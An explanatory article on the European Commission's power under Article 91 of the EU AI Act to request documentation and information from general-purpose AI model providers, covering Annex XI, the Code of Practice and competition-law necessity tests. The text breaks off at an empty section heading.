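# Documentation and information requests to general-purpose AI model providers under the EU AI Act

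## The EU rules for AI models and the bodies that enforce them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the large models that such products can be built on, which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train once and then offer for many uses. Outsiders can try such a model, but the company's internal records hold the details of how it trained the model, what tests it ran and why it judged the results good enough for release. Article 91 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, require the company to provide the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any additional information the Commission needs to judge whether the company complies. The power has applied since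 2 August 2026, and the Commission first used it later that month.

### Models, providers and systemic risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different applications. How the company distributes the model does not matter. The definition covers a model that writes, translates and programs, for example, but not one that only reads chest X-rays. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It does not specify how much generality is significant. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission suggests 10^23 operations of training computation as a rough marker, but this is only an indication, and the guidelines behind it are not binding.

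The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time. According to the Commission's FAQ, this includes offering the model through downloads, cloud services or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model), or integrating it into an application. It also includes using a model only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Only some modifications to someone else's model make a company the provider of a new one.

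Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, and the Commission may then turn to that representative for the information it has requested.

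Providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51*, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

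Because capability is difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these operations per second, would reach the threshold in less than twelve days.

The 10^25 threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities is becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the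 consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, the longer the figure remains, the more models it will catch that are no longer among the most advanced, and the more providers the Commission will be able to ask for a risk assessment.

### What providers owe

Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider. The provider must draw up technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and supply it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. In addition, it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Models under a free and open-source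 licence are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform these companies if their weights (the numerical values that training produces), architecture and usage information are public and they do not carry systemic risk.

*Article 55* adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, keep track of serious incidents, and report those incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *The EU AI Act* (2024), also lists an adequate level of cybersecurity among these duties. The documentation that a provider draws up under Article 55 can be requested, as can the file under Article 53.

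Both articles leave the method largely to the provider. Article 55 alone, for example, does not establish what counts as a sufficient risk assessment. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which the AI Office developed with providers and other interested parties, turns the duties into more concrete commitments. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and identifies Meta as the most prominent provider that has not signed. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, but must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

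Compliance with a harmonised European standard creates a presumption that the provider meets the obligations the standard covers, but adherence to the Code does not. The legislators stated this in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The same law removed the Commission's option of approving a code by implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. Article 53 still mentions an "approved" code, a leftover that recital 41 resolves by referring to codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A signatory may therefore rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still ask for the evidence. Signing does have a practical advantage. Christoph notes that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories increased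 trust and warns other providers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

### The Commission and the AI Office

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is by definition a function of the Commission and, unlike an EU agency, has no separate legal personality. Its staff do the supervising, using the Commission's powers. The Act sometimes refers to the Commission and sometimes to the AI Office, occasionally within a single article, but references to the Office count as references to the Commission. Under Article 91, for instance, the Commission sends the request, but the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider beforehand.

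National market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems, have no enforcement powers over general-purpose models, but they may ask the Commission to use its powers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue an alert about a systemic risk or ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model.

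The law firm CMS observes that the AI Office may take the "necessary actions" to enforce the rules on models, but lacks the specific investigative tools that the Commission has under the EU's two main laws on digital platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Omnibus has made this gap more noticeable. It extended the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, and added powers to enter business premises, examine records and question staff when supervising those systems. Parliament and Council did not add the same powers for the models themselves. Unless the Commission evaluates a model, it will therefore rely heavily on what the provider chooses to write down and send to know what happened inside the company.

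Staffing is another constraint. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus now requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of posts still depends on the budget negotiations.

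### Four powers, from questions to fines

The Commission's powers over providers form a sequence that naturally begins with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission asks for documentation or additional information, states why it is asking and sets a deadline.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if no information request has failed first. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for evaluations and fines, this access may cover the model's weights and source code and include every level of access that the provider's employees have.

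Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask a provider to comply with Article 53, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

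Christoph presents the first three powers as designed to escalate, which seems right as a description of ordinary practice, but the Commission does not always have to use them in order. It must do so when requesting measures to mitigate a systemic risk, which it may do only where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can request that a provider comply with Article 53 without meeting this condition. It can also impose a fine before reaching the end of the sequence, since failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly, is itself a ground for one. Stan (2026) rightly pointed this out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect.

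The procedural regulation also lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model or request measures before it opens any proceedings aimed at a fine. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may order interim measures if an infringement appears likely on a first examination (a prima facie infringement). These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

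### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. The bans on certain AI practices began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the duties of model providers on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties took effect a year later. Article 113, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applied Chapter V, which contains the duties, from 2 August 2025 but excluded Article 101 on fines. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 are in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. For the twelve months in between, the duties were binding, and the Commission could discuss them with providers but could not enforce them.

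The Digital Omnibus did not change this timetable. The delay that drew much of the publicity affects high-risk AI systems, whose main requirements now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Parliament and Council did not change the classification of models, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93 or the provision on fines.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives this date correctly but puts the start of the duties for all other models in August 2026, confusing the obligations with their enforcement. The extra time applies to the older model, not to the company. If the Commission asks in autumn 2026 for the technical documentation of a model from early 2025, the provider can reasonably reply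 that the file is not yet due, but it cannot give that reply for a model it first released in the EU in March 2026.

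## The documentation a provider must be able to hand over

Article 91(1) first covers documents that should already exist. The Commission may request the "documentation drawn up by the provider in accordance with Articles 53 and 55". The main item is the technical documentation under Article 53. The provider does not send this to the AI Office at release, but hands it over if the Office asks, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a national authority.

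Article 55 expressly requires documents on adversarial testing and serious incidents, but not a written risk assessment. A provider will usually have some record of its risk assessment anyway, because it could hardly prove that it had done one otherwise. The Code of Practice specifies what that record must contain for providers that have signed it.

### What Annex XI covers

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Section 1 applies to all providers, who must give the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (*Annex XI*, online copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). A start-up with a modest chat model can therefore describe its training in less detail than OpenAI would, but it must still cover the subject.

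The file begins with a general description of the model, which covers its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can become part of, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the methods of distribution and the licence. The description also covers the architecture, the number of parameters (which include weights), and the type and format of inputs and outputs, such as text or images. Much of this is on a commercial model's product page, although companies often don't disclose the number of parameters.

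The next, more detailed part covers the tools and infrastructure that others need to build the model into a product, and then the design of the model and its training. For the design and training, the provider must describe the key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. This is the only place in Section 1 where a provider must give reasons as well as facts.

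The provider gives the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, the number of data points, and their scope and main characteristics. It explains how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

The provider must also state the computing resources and time used to train the model. The Commission can use the number of operations to check the model against the 10^25 threshold.

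Finally, the provider gives the model's known or estimated energy consumption, which it may calculate from the computing resources used. If 10,000 chips each drew one kilowatt for 60 days, the estimate would be 14,400 megawatt-hours. Under Article 53, the Commission may adopt delegated acts that set methods for measuring computing and energy, so that figures from different companies can be compared. It may also amend Annex XI by delegated act as the technology develops.

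Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria and metrics it used, and its method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its internal or external adversarial testing and the ways it adapted the model, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and alignment (shaping the model's behaviour to match what its developers intend). Finally, it must explain, where applicable, how the software components of the system architecture build on or feed into each other.

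Annex XI has no item for the provider's conclusions. A company could supply every evaluation result without giving its estimate of the risk, the level of risk it was prepared to accept, or its reasons for releasing the model. Section 1 has a smaller gap in that it does not list evaluation results, even though Article 53 includes them in the documentation of every model. Because the annex is only a minimum, the more natural reading is that providers of ordinary models owe those results too.

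### How the Code divides the material

Signatories of the Code spread this information across several documents. The transparency chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) covers Section 1 of Annex XI. The chapter for models with systemic risk, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers Section 2 and the duties in Article 55. The documents reach the AI Office in different ways, and signatories must keep them for different periods.

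| Document | How it reaches the AI Office | What the public sees | How long the signatory keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation, on the Code's form or in another format | On request | Nothing, unless the signatory chooses to publish it | Every version, until 10 years after the model's placing on the market |
| Safety and Security Framework | Unasked, within five business days of internal approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | No stated period |
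| Model Report | Unasked, by the time the model is on the market | A summary, on the same condition | No stated period |
| Serious incident reports | Unasked, with a first report normally due within 2 to 15 days | No publication required | At least 5 years |
| Technical records under Commitment 10 | On request | No publication required | At least 10 years after the model's placing on the market |
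| Records of processes and key decisions under Commitment 10 | On request | No publication required | No clearly stated period |

The ten-year periods matter most for documents that the AI Office does not receive automatically. Article 53 sets no retention period, but Article 54 requires the authorised representative of a non-EU provider to keep a copy of the Annex XI file for ten years after the model is placed on the market.

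### The Model Documentation Form

The Model Documentation Form is a template for the information that Article 53 requires. Signatories to the Code may use another format, but they must have documented everything on the Form by the time they place the model on the market. Ticks beside each item show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (the Code's term for companies that build AI systems on the model).

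The AI Office generally gets the most precise figures. It can obtain the amount of training computation to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. It can also obtain the total number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. For training time, the AI Office can obtain the number of days and chip-days, and national authorities get a range such as three to six months.

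The Form recommends 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on how and why the provider made its key design choices. All the recommended lengths total about 3,000 words, so a completed Form is a summary of how the provider built its model. Anyone who wants the training logs or internal discussions behind it will have to request them separately.

The Form does not match the Act exactly. It marks the technical means of integration as information for downstream providers only, although Annex XI includes them in the file for the authorities. This should rarely matter, because signatories also commit to providing additional information that the AI Office needs. The lack of a field for evaluation results is more significant. A signatory whose model does not carry systemic risk could complete the whole Form without recording how the model performed in tests.

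Signatories promise to answer a request under Article 91 with the information "in its most up-to-date form", which on its own would give the Commission only the latest version. But Article 91 does not limit the Commission to that version, and keeping old versions for ten years would have little point if the Commission could not ask for them. If the Commission wants to compare a provider's description of a model at release with the one given after an incident, it should name both versions in the request.

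xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It is therefore in the same position on transparency and copyright as a company that never signed, and it must still produce the full Annex XI file.

### The Safety and Security Framework

The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires it to include and justify the criteria the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally risk tiers defined by what a model can do. For example, a tier for biological risk might begin when a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The company broadly describes the safeguards each tier would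 require. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

The Framework must also explain when during a model's development the company runs additional, lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to proceed. It must identify who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities companies must allocate: overseeing the management of risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. An example Framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, also has sections on record keeping, public documentation and readiness for serious incidents.

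A signatory must approve its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy.

At least once a year, the signatory must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must cover any instances in which the company did not follow the Framework, and why. The measure on notifying the AI Office mentions only the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have a company's rules without the company's account of when it broke them, and would have to request that account.

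### The Model Report

The Framework covers a company's general approach, and the Model Report applies it to a particular model. A signatory may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain its handling of one without referring to the others. The report describes the model, its versions, how people use or will use it, and how the company intends it to behave. This includes the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user's first message) and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

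The signatory must then justify in detail why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. Annex XI omits these conclusions, so the Model Report is the most useful document for understanding how a company judged its own model.

The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. The signatory explains how it ran and scored the tests and what it did to bring out the model's full capabilities. It compares the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. It must describe the safeguards' limitations and attach any available reports from independent evaluators. If no independent evaluator took part, it must explain why the Code allowed this.

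For each relevant evaluation, the signatory includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples help the AI Office see what a test involved, but five are too few to reliably reveal an occasional fault. If a fault appeared in 10% of outputs, five random samples would miss it about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The signatory must also include any outputs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and provide a sufficiently large number of random samples if the AI Office asks.

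The Model Report may contain redactions only where national security laws require them. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office can therefore receive the reasons for releasing a model about three weeks before the supporting test results, when the model is already on the market.

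The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a new capability. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one the signatory has already assessed.

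The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but that number could rise as more models pass the ageing 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Providers also report serious incidents without being asked. If the model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the first report is due within two days. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

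Providers submit all these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office should already have a signatory's Framework and Model Report, so it will mainly need Article 91 to request overdue documents and the material supporting those it has.

### Records that stay with the company

Commitment 10 of the Safety and Security chapter covers much of that material. Signatories must keep detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations they conducted and the safety measures they put in place, and have them ready for the AI Office.

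Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. If they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, they need a record of why they chose it. They do not have to store all this in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks. A company can therefore search its meeting minutes and test logs after a request arrives, provided it kept them.

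The Code is less clear about how long a provider must keep records of its processes and decisions. The ten-year rule comes directly after the list of technical descriptions and before the paragraph on processes and decisions, so a company that deleted the minutes of a release meeting after two years could argue that it had complied. It seems better to read the rule as covering these records too, since they exist to show the AI Office that the company followed the chapter, but the wording does not settle the question.

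### Similar documents with other readers

Article 53 also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The technical documentation contains more detail, such as precise quantities of data and how the data was selected and filtered. Because the summary must be public, the Commission can find out that it is missing without sending a request for information.

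Providers must offer another set of information, without waiting for a request, to companies that build products on a model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. According to the Commission's FAQ, the information includes the model's intended tasks, its inputs and outputs, the requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Signatories commit to answering justified requests for further information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. However, the Form's figures for training computation and energy, and its reasons for design choices, are reserved for the authorities.

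A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and safety tests, usually at release. The AI Act does not require one, and the developer decides what to include. A system card may overlap with the Model Report, and a signatory could use it as the public summary that the Code sometimes requires. The Code also allows signatories to provide the Model Report itself through a public link, so a system card could serve as the Model Report, but only if it contained everything the Code requires, including the detailed justification and the samples from each evaluation. Publishing even a thorough system card does not release a provider from its duty to maintain the Annex XI file.

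### Open-source, modified and undocumented models

A provider of an exempt open-source model has no Annex XI file to hand over. In its FAQ, the European Commission adds that the exemption applies only if the licence is free of monetisation. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Outsiders can examine the published weights and architecture, but these do not show how much energy training used or why the developer made its design choices. To get that information, the Commission would have to use its power to request additional information.

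The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-source developer whose training run passes 10^25 operations takes a risk if it does not prepare the documentation. It may argue to the Commission that its model does not belong in that category. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties, including documentation, apply from the moment the model met the threshold, not from the date of the decision.

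A company that fine-tunes another provider's model usually doesn't have to provide this documentation. Under the Commission's FAQ, it counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24. A company that used 10^22 operations to adapt the model for legal work would be far below that, and the Commission would have to ask the original provider for the documentation.

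A company that used 3 × 10^24 operations to modify a model would exceed the limit, but the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* restrict its commitments to the modification. Its file would cover the changes and the new training data, and name the original model. The Commission would need both companies' files to see how the final model was made. If the original model carries systemic risk, however, the company that becomes the new provider must meet the systemic-risk duties in full, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

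The one-third rule may not always decide whether a company becomes a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes it as a rule of thumb and regards a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the main test. The FAQ suggests that a company would not become a provider if it used very little computation to remove a model's safeguards against helping to build weapons, but under the test that CMS describes, it might. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision.

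A provider may also reply that it never wrote the requested document. If that document is the Annex XI file and no exemption applies, the reply amounts to admitting an infringement, because Article 53 requires the provider to draw up the file before anyone asks for it. Writing the file after the request would give the Commission the facts but would not undo the earlier breach. The provider would also have to be honest about when it wrote the file, since a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

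A signatory of the Code without a Model Report would have broken a voluntary commitment and lost its chosen way of showing that it complies with Article 55. It would then need other evidence that it had assessed and mitigated the risks. A company that has not signed the Code does not have to produce a Model Report, but the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects such companies to report how they intend to comply with the Act.

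The first half of Article 91(1) does not require a provider to hand over a document that no rule required it to write, such as an internal memo comparing its model with a competitor's. The Commission can still ask for the facts such a memo would contain if it needs them to assess compliance.

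## Additional information and the test of necessity

The second half of Article 91(1) lets the Commission go beyond the required documents and request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This could cover almost anything a company knows about its model, such as an engineer's test log, the number of people who checked a result, or the date a manager approved the release. Under this wording, the request must be for information, the Commission must need that information, and the need must arise from a duty under the Act.

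### Information, necessity and a duty

The Act does not define "information". The word naturally covers existing documents and data, and answers that the company has to write in response to a request. For example, if the Commission asks how many of a model's biology tests were reviewed by outside experts, an employee may need an afternoon to count them, but the facts already exist. A request to run a new test is different because it seeks a fact that nobody yet knows. Article 91 is better read as not covering such requests, because Article 92 gives the Commission a separate power to test the model itself.

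Only the provider or its representative has to answer a request under Article 91. A laboratory that tested the model for the provider, or a cloud company that hosted the training, has no such duty, so the Commission must ask the provider for whatever they reported to it.

In the European Commission's online text of Article 91, the word "necessary" qualifies only the additional information. The Act already obliges the provider to supply the Annex XI file on request, so the Commission does not have to show that it needs the file. For anything else, it must be able to connect its request to the provider's compliance "with this Regulation". That phrase covers more than Articles 53 and 55. It includes the duty, mentioned in the Commission's FAQ, to notify the Commission of a model in development that the provider knows will be among the most advanced. The date on which engineers planned a training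 run above 10^25 operations could show whether a company notified on time, even if no rule required it to record that date. A request for the company's sales forecasts to help the Commission plan its industrial policy would fail, because no duty in the Act depends on them.

Requests on behalf of the scientific panel have a different test. The information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks, so it does not have to bear on whether a particular provider complied. Article 91(1) omits the word "proportionate", but this makes little practical difference because proportionality is a general principle of EU law that limits the Commission anyway.

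### Where information ends and access begins

Under Article 91, the provider tells the Commission about the model, whereas Article 92 lets the Commission or its appointed experts examine the model themselves. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, evaluators may get access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds and require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

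Article 92 also has stricter conditions than Article 91. The AI Office must first consult the Board, and a request for access must state reasons as well as a purpose. The Commission would avoid both requirements if it could obtain a model's weights under Article 91 by calling them information.

Source code is a harder case because a company can send it like any other document. The procedural regulation lists source code alongside "any other information" in its rules on how providers respond to preliminary findings. But Article 92 expressly lists source code as a means of access for evaluations, which gives a provider good grounds for refusing to send its whole codebase under Article 91. It would have weaker grounds for withholding, for example, forty lines of code that scored a particular test, since they explain a result it has already reported.

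Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information obtained under Article 91 is "insufficient". This order makes sense because an evaluation is more burdensome than a set of questions and exposes a company's most valuable secrets, so the Commission should normally ask first. But honest written answers can still leave gaps. Suppose a provider reports that its model refused 98% of 5,000 requests for help with making a pathogen. Even if this answer is correct and complete, the Commission would not know whether more skilled testers could have obtained that help. Information can therefore be "insufficient" for what the Commission needs to know when the provider has answered well.

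A provider that answers an information request badly makes an evaluation more likely, but it could still argue that the Commission should have sent a follow-up question before demanding access. Article 92 does not require a second request. However, proportionality favours the less burdensome of two suitable measures, so the argument has some merit if one more answer would have supplied the missing information.

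Documents a company volunteers do not count as information gathered under Article 91. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent requests to the two companies after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. If the Office later wanted to evaluate their models under Article 92(1)(a), it would have to show that the answers to its requests were also insufficient. It would not need to show this if it were investigating a systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b).

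### Information in real time

A live data feed is difficult to classify. Article 14(4) of the procedural regulation treats it as information, covering "real or near real-time information shared through APIs" or equivalent means, but the provider delivers it through the kind of interface that evaluators use to access a model. The Commission defines the method and duration of the sharing, and may first invite the provider to propose another method.

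To decide which article applies, it seems better to look at what the Commission can do through the interface than at the technology. Suppose a company counts how often its safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks, and the Commission wants the hourly count for 30 days after a change to those safeguards. The company could send the same 720 figures in a spreadsheet at the end of the month, so Article 91 is a plausible basis for getting them through the interface. If the interface also lets officials enter their own prompts and see how the model responds, they are testing the model and need to rely on Article 92.

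A provider might object that Article 14(4) applies only to evaluations and proceedings for fines, which are the regulation's stated subject. The Commission could reply that the article's opening paragraph covers the transmission of any information, without mentioning either. Even on this wider reading, Article 14(4) governs only how information is transmitted, so the duty to supply it must come from Article 91 or 92.

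Article 91 does not limit the Commission to past facts, although a provider could object that the figures do not yet exist when the request arrives. A short data feed to check a particular duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks, seems defensible. A feed with no end date would be permanent monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a request set a period for the answer.

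### What the courts require in competition law

The Act does not specify whether "necessary" means indispensable or merely useful. The EU courts have dealt with this question in competition law, where Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission require companies to provide "all necessary information" about suspected cartels and abuses of market power.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how precisely the Commission must explain the purpose of an information request. The Commission had sent the German cement producer a 94-page questionnaire covering transactions in twelve countries over ten years. Its explanation was two short paragraphs that mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in the markets for cement and related products. The General Court, the EU's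 lower court, criticised this wording but accepted it.

The Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the Commission's decision. Whether information is necessary depends on the purpose of the request, so neither the company nor a court can judge necessity if the purpose is vague. The Commission did not have to reveal all its evidence or provide a full legal analysis, but it had to make its suspicions clear. It added to the confusion by asking about Denmark and Greece, which were not among the ten countries it had named when it opened the proceedings. The Court also found that the Commission knew enough to be more specific, since more than two years had passed since its first inspections.

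The Court did not decide whether the 94 pages of questions were necessary. It also did not rule on HeidelbergCement's argument that a company has no duty to prepare and process information for the Commission, so the judgment does not establish how much work a request may impose.

The General Court of the European Union directly addressed necessity in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The Commission suspected that Facebook had used its data to shut out competitors. After two rounds of written questions, it demanded every document containing certain search terms from about seven years of three people's files. The terms included everyday phrases such as "for free", "big question" and "not good for us", and Meta called the demand a fishing expedition.

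The General Court upheld the request. It held that information is necessary if the Commission, when it sends the request, has reasonable grounds to think that the answer might help show whether the company committed the suspected infringement. This makes "necessary" much closer in meaning to "useful" than to "indispensable". The Commission may ask for more information even when it already has proof of an infringement, for instance to find out how long the infringement lasted.

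The everyday phrases passed the necessity test because the Commission could trace each one to a Facebook email about the conduct it was investigating. "Big question", for example, came from an email with an instruction to deny certain operators access to Facebook's interfaces. The Commission did not have to justify every search term in its decision, and a term was not unlawful just because it also produced irrelevant documents. Meta could ask for irrelevant documents back, but its lawyers could not filter them out beforehand, because the Commission could not have checked what they had removed.

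The General Court examined only the search terms that Meta had properly challenged and refused to assess the necessity of the request as a whole. Meta contests this refusal in a parallel case (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-496/23 P*, 2024). The outcome could matter to AI providers, because 300 questions may be excessive together even if each is reasonable. At the appeal hearing, the Commission's lawyer described search terms as common practice among competition authorities and said there were hundreds of them, while Meta alleged thousands (Cyprus Mail, *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook*, 2025). In February 2026, Advocate General Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing Meta's appeals. He considers that necessity cannot depend on numbers alone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the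 dismissal of the appeals*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations.

### How far the analogy goes

Both judgments interpret competition law, so applying them to Article 91 is an argument by analogy. The analogy is strong because Article 91, like Article 18 of the competition regulation, requires the Commission to state the purpose of its request and specify the information it wants. The Commission's general duties to give reasons and act proportionately also apply in both fields.

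The main difference is that a competition request has to identify a suspected infringement. Article 91 refers only to "assessing compliance", which the Commission can do without suspecting anyone. The closest equivalent of the *Meta* test is therefore whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information may help it determine whether the provider has met a particular duty. To satisfy *HeidelbergCement*, the Commission would have to name that duty. "Assessing compliance with the AI Act" would be too vague a purpose for a long questionnaire, while "assessing whether the evaluation of model X for cyberattack capabilities was state of the art, as Article 55 requires" would be precise enough.

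Providers may also be able to rely on the Court's point about timing. The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with them since 2025, and the Code's signatories send it their Model Reports. The more the AI Office has learned from these, the harder a vague request will be to defend. The Commission can reply that it can understand a company's methods in general and still not know where the problems are.

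The judgments concerned formal decisions, but competition law also allows simple requests by letter. The first letters under Article 91 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016), expected the limits on formal decisions to restrain simple requests as well. That seems right for the necessity requirement, since it appears in Article 91 itself and applies whatever the Commission calls its letter.

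### Raw evaluation transcripts

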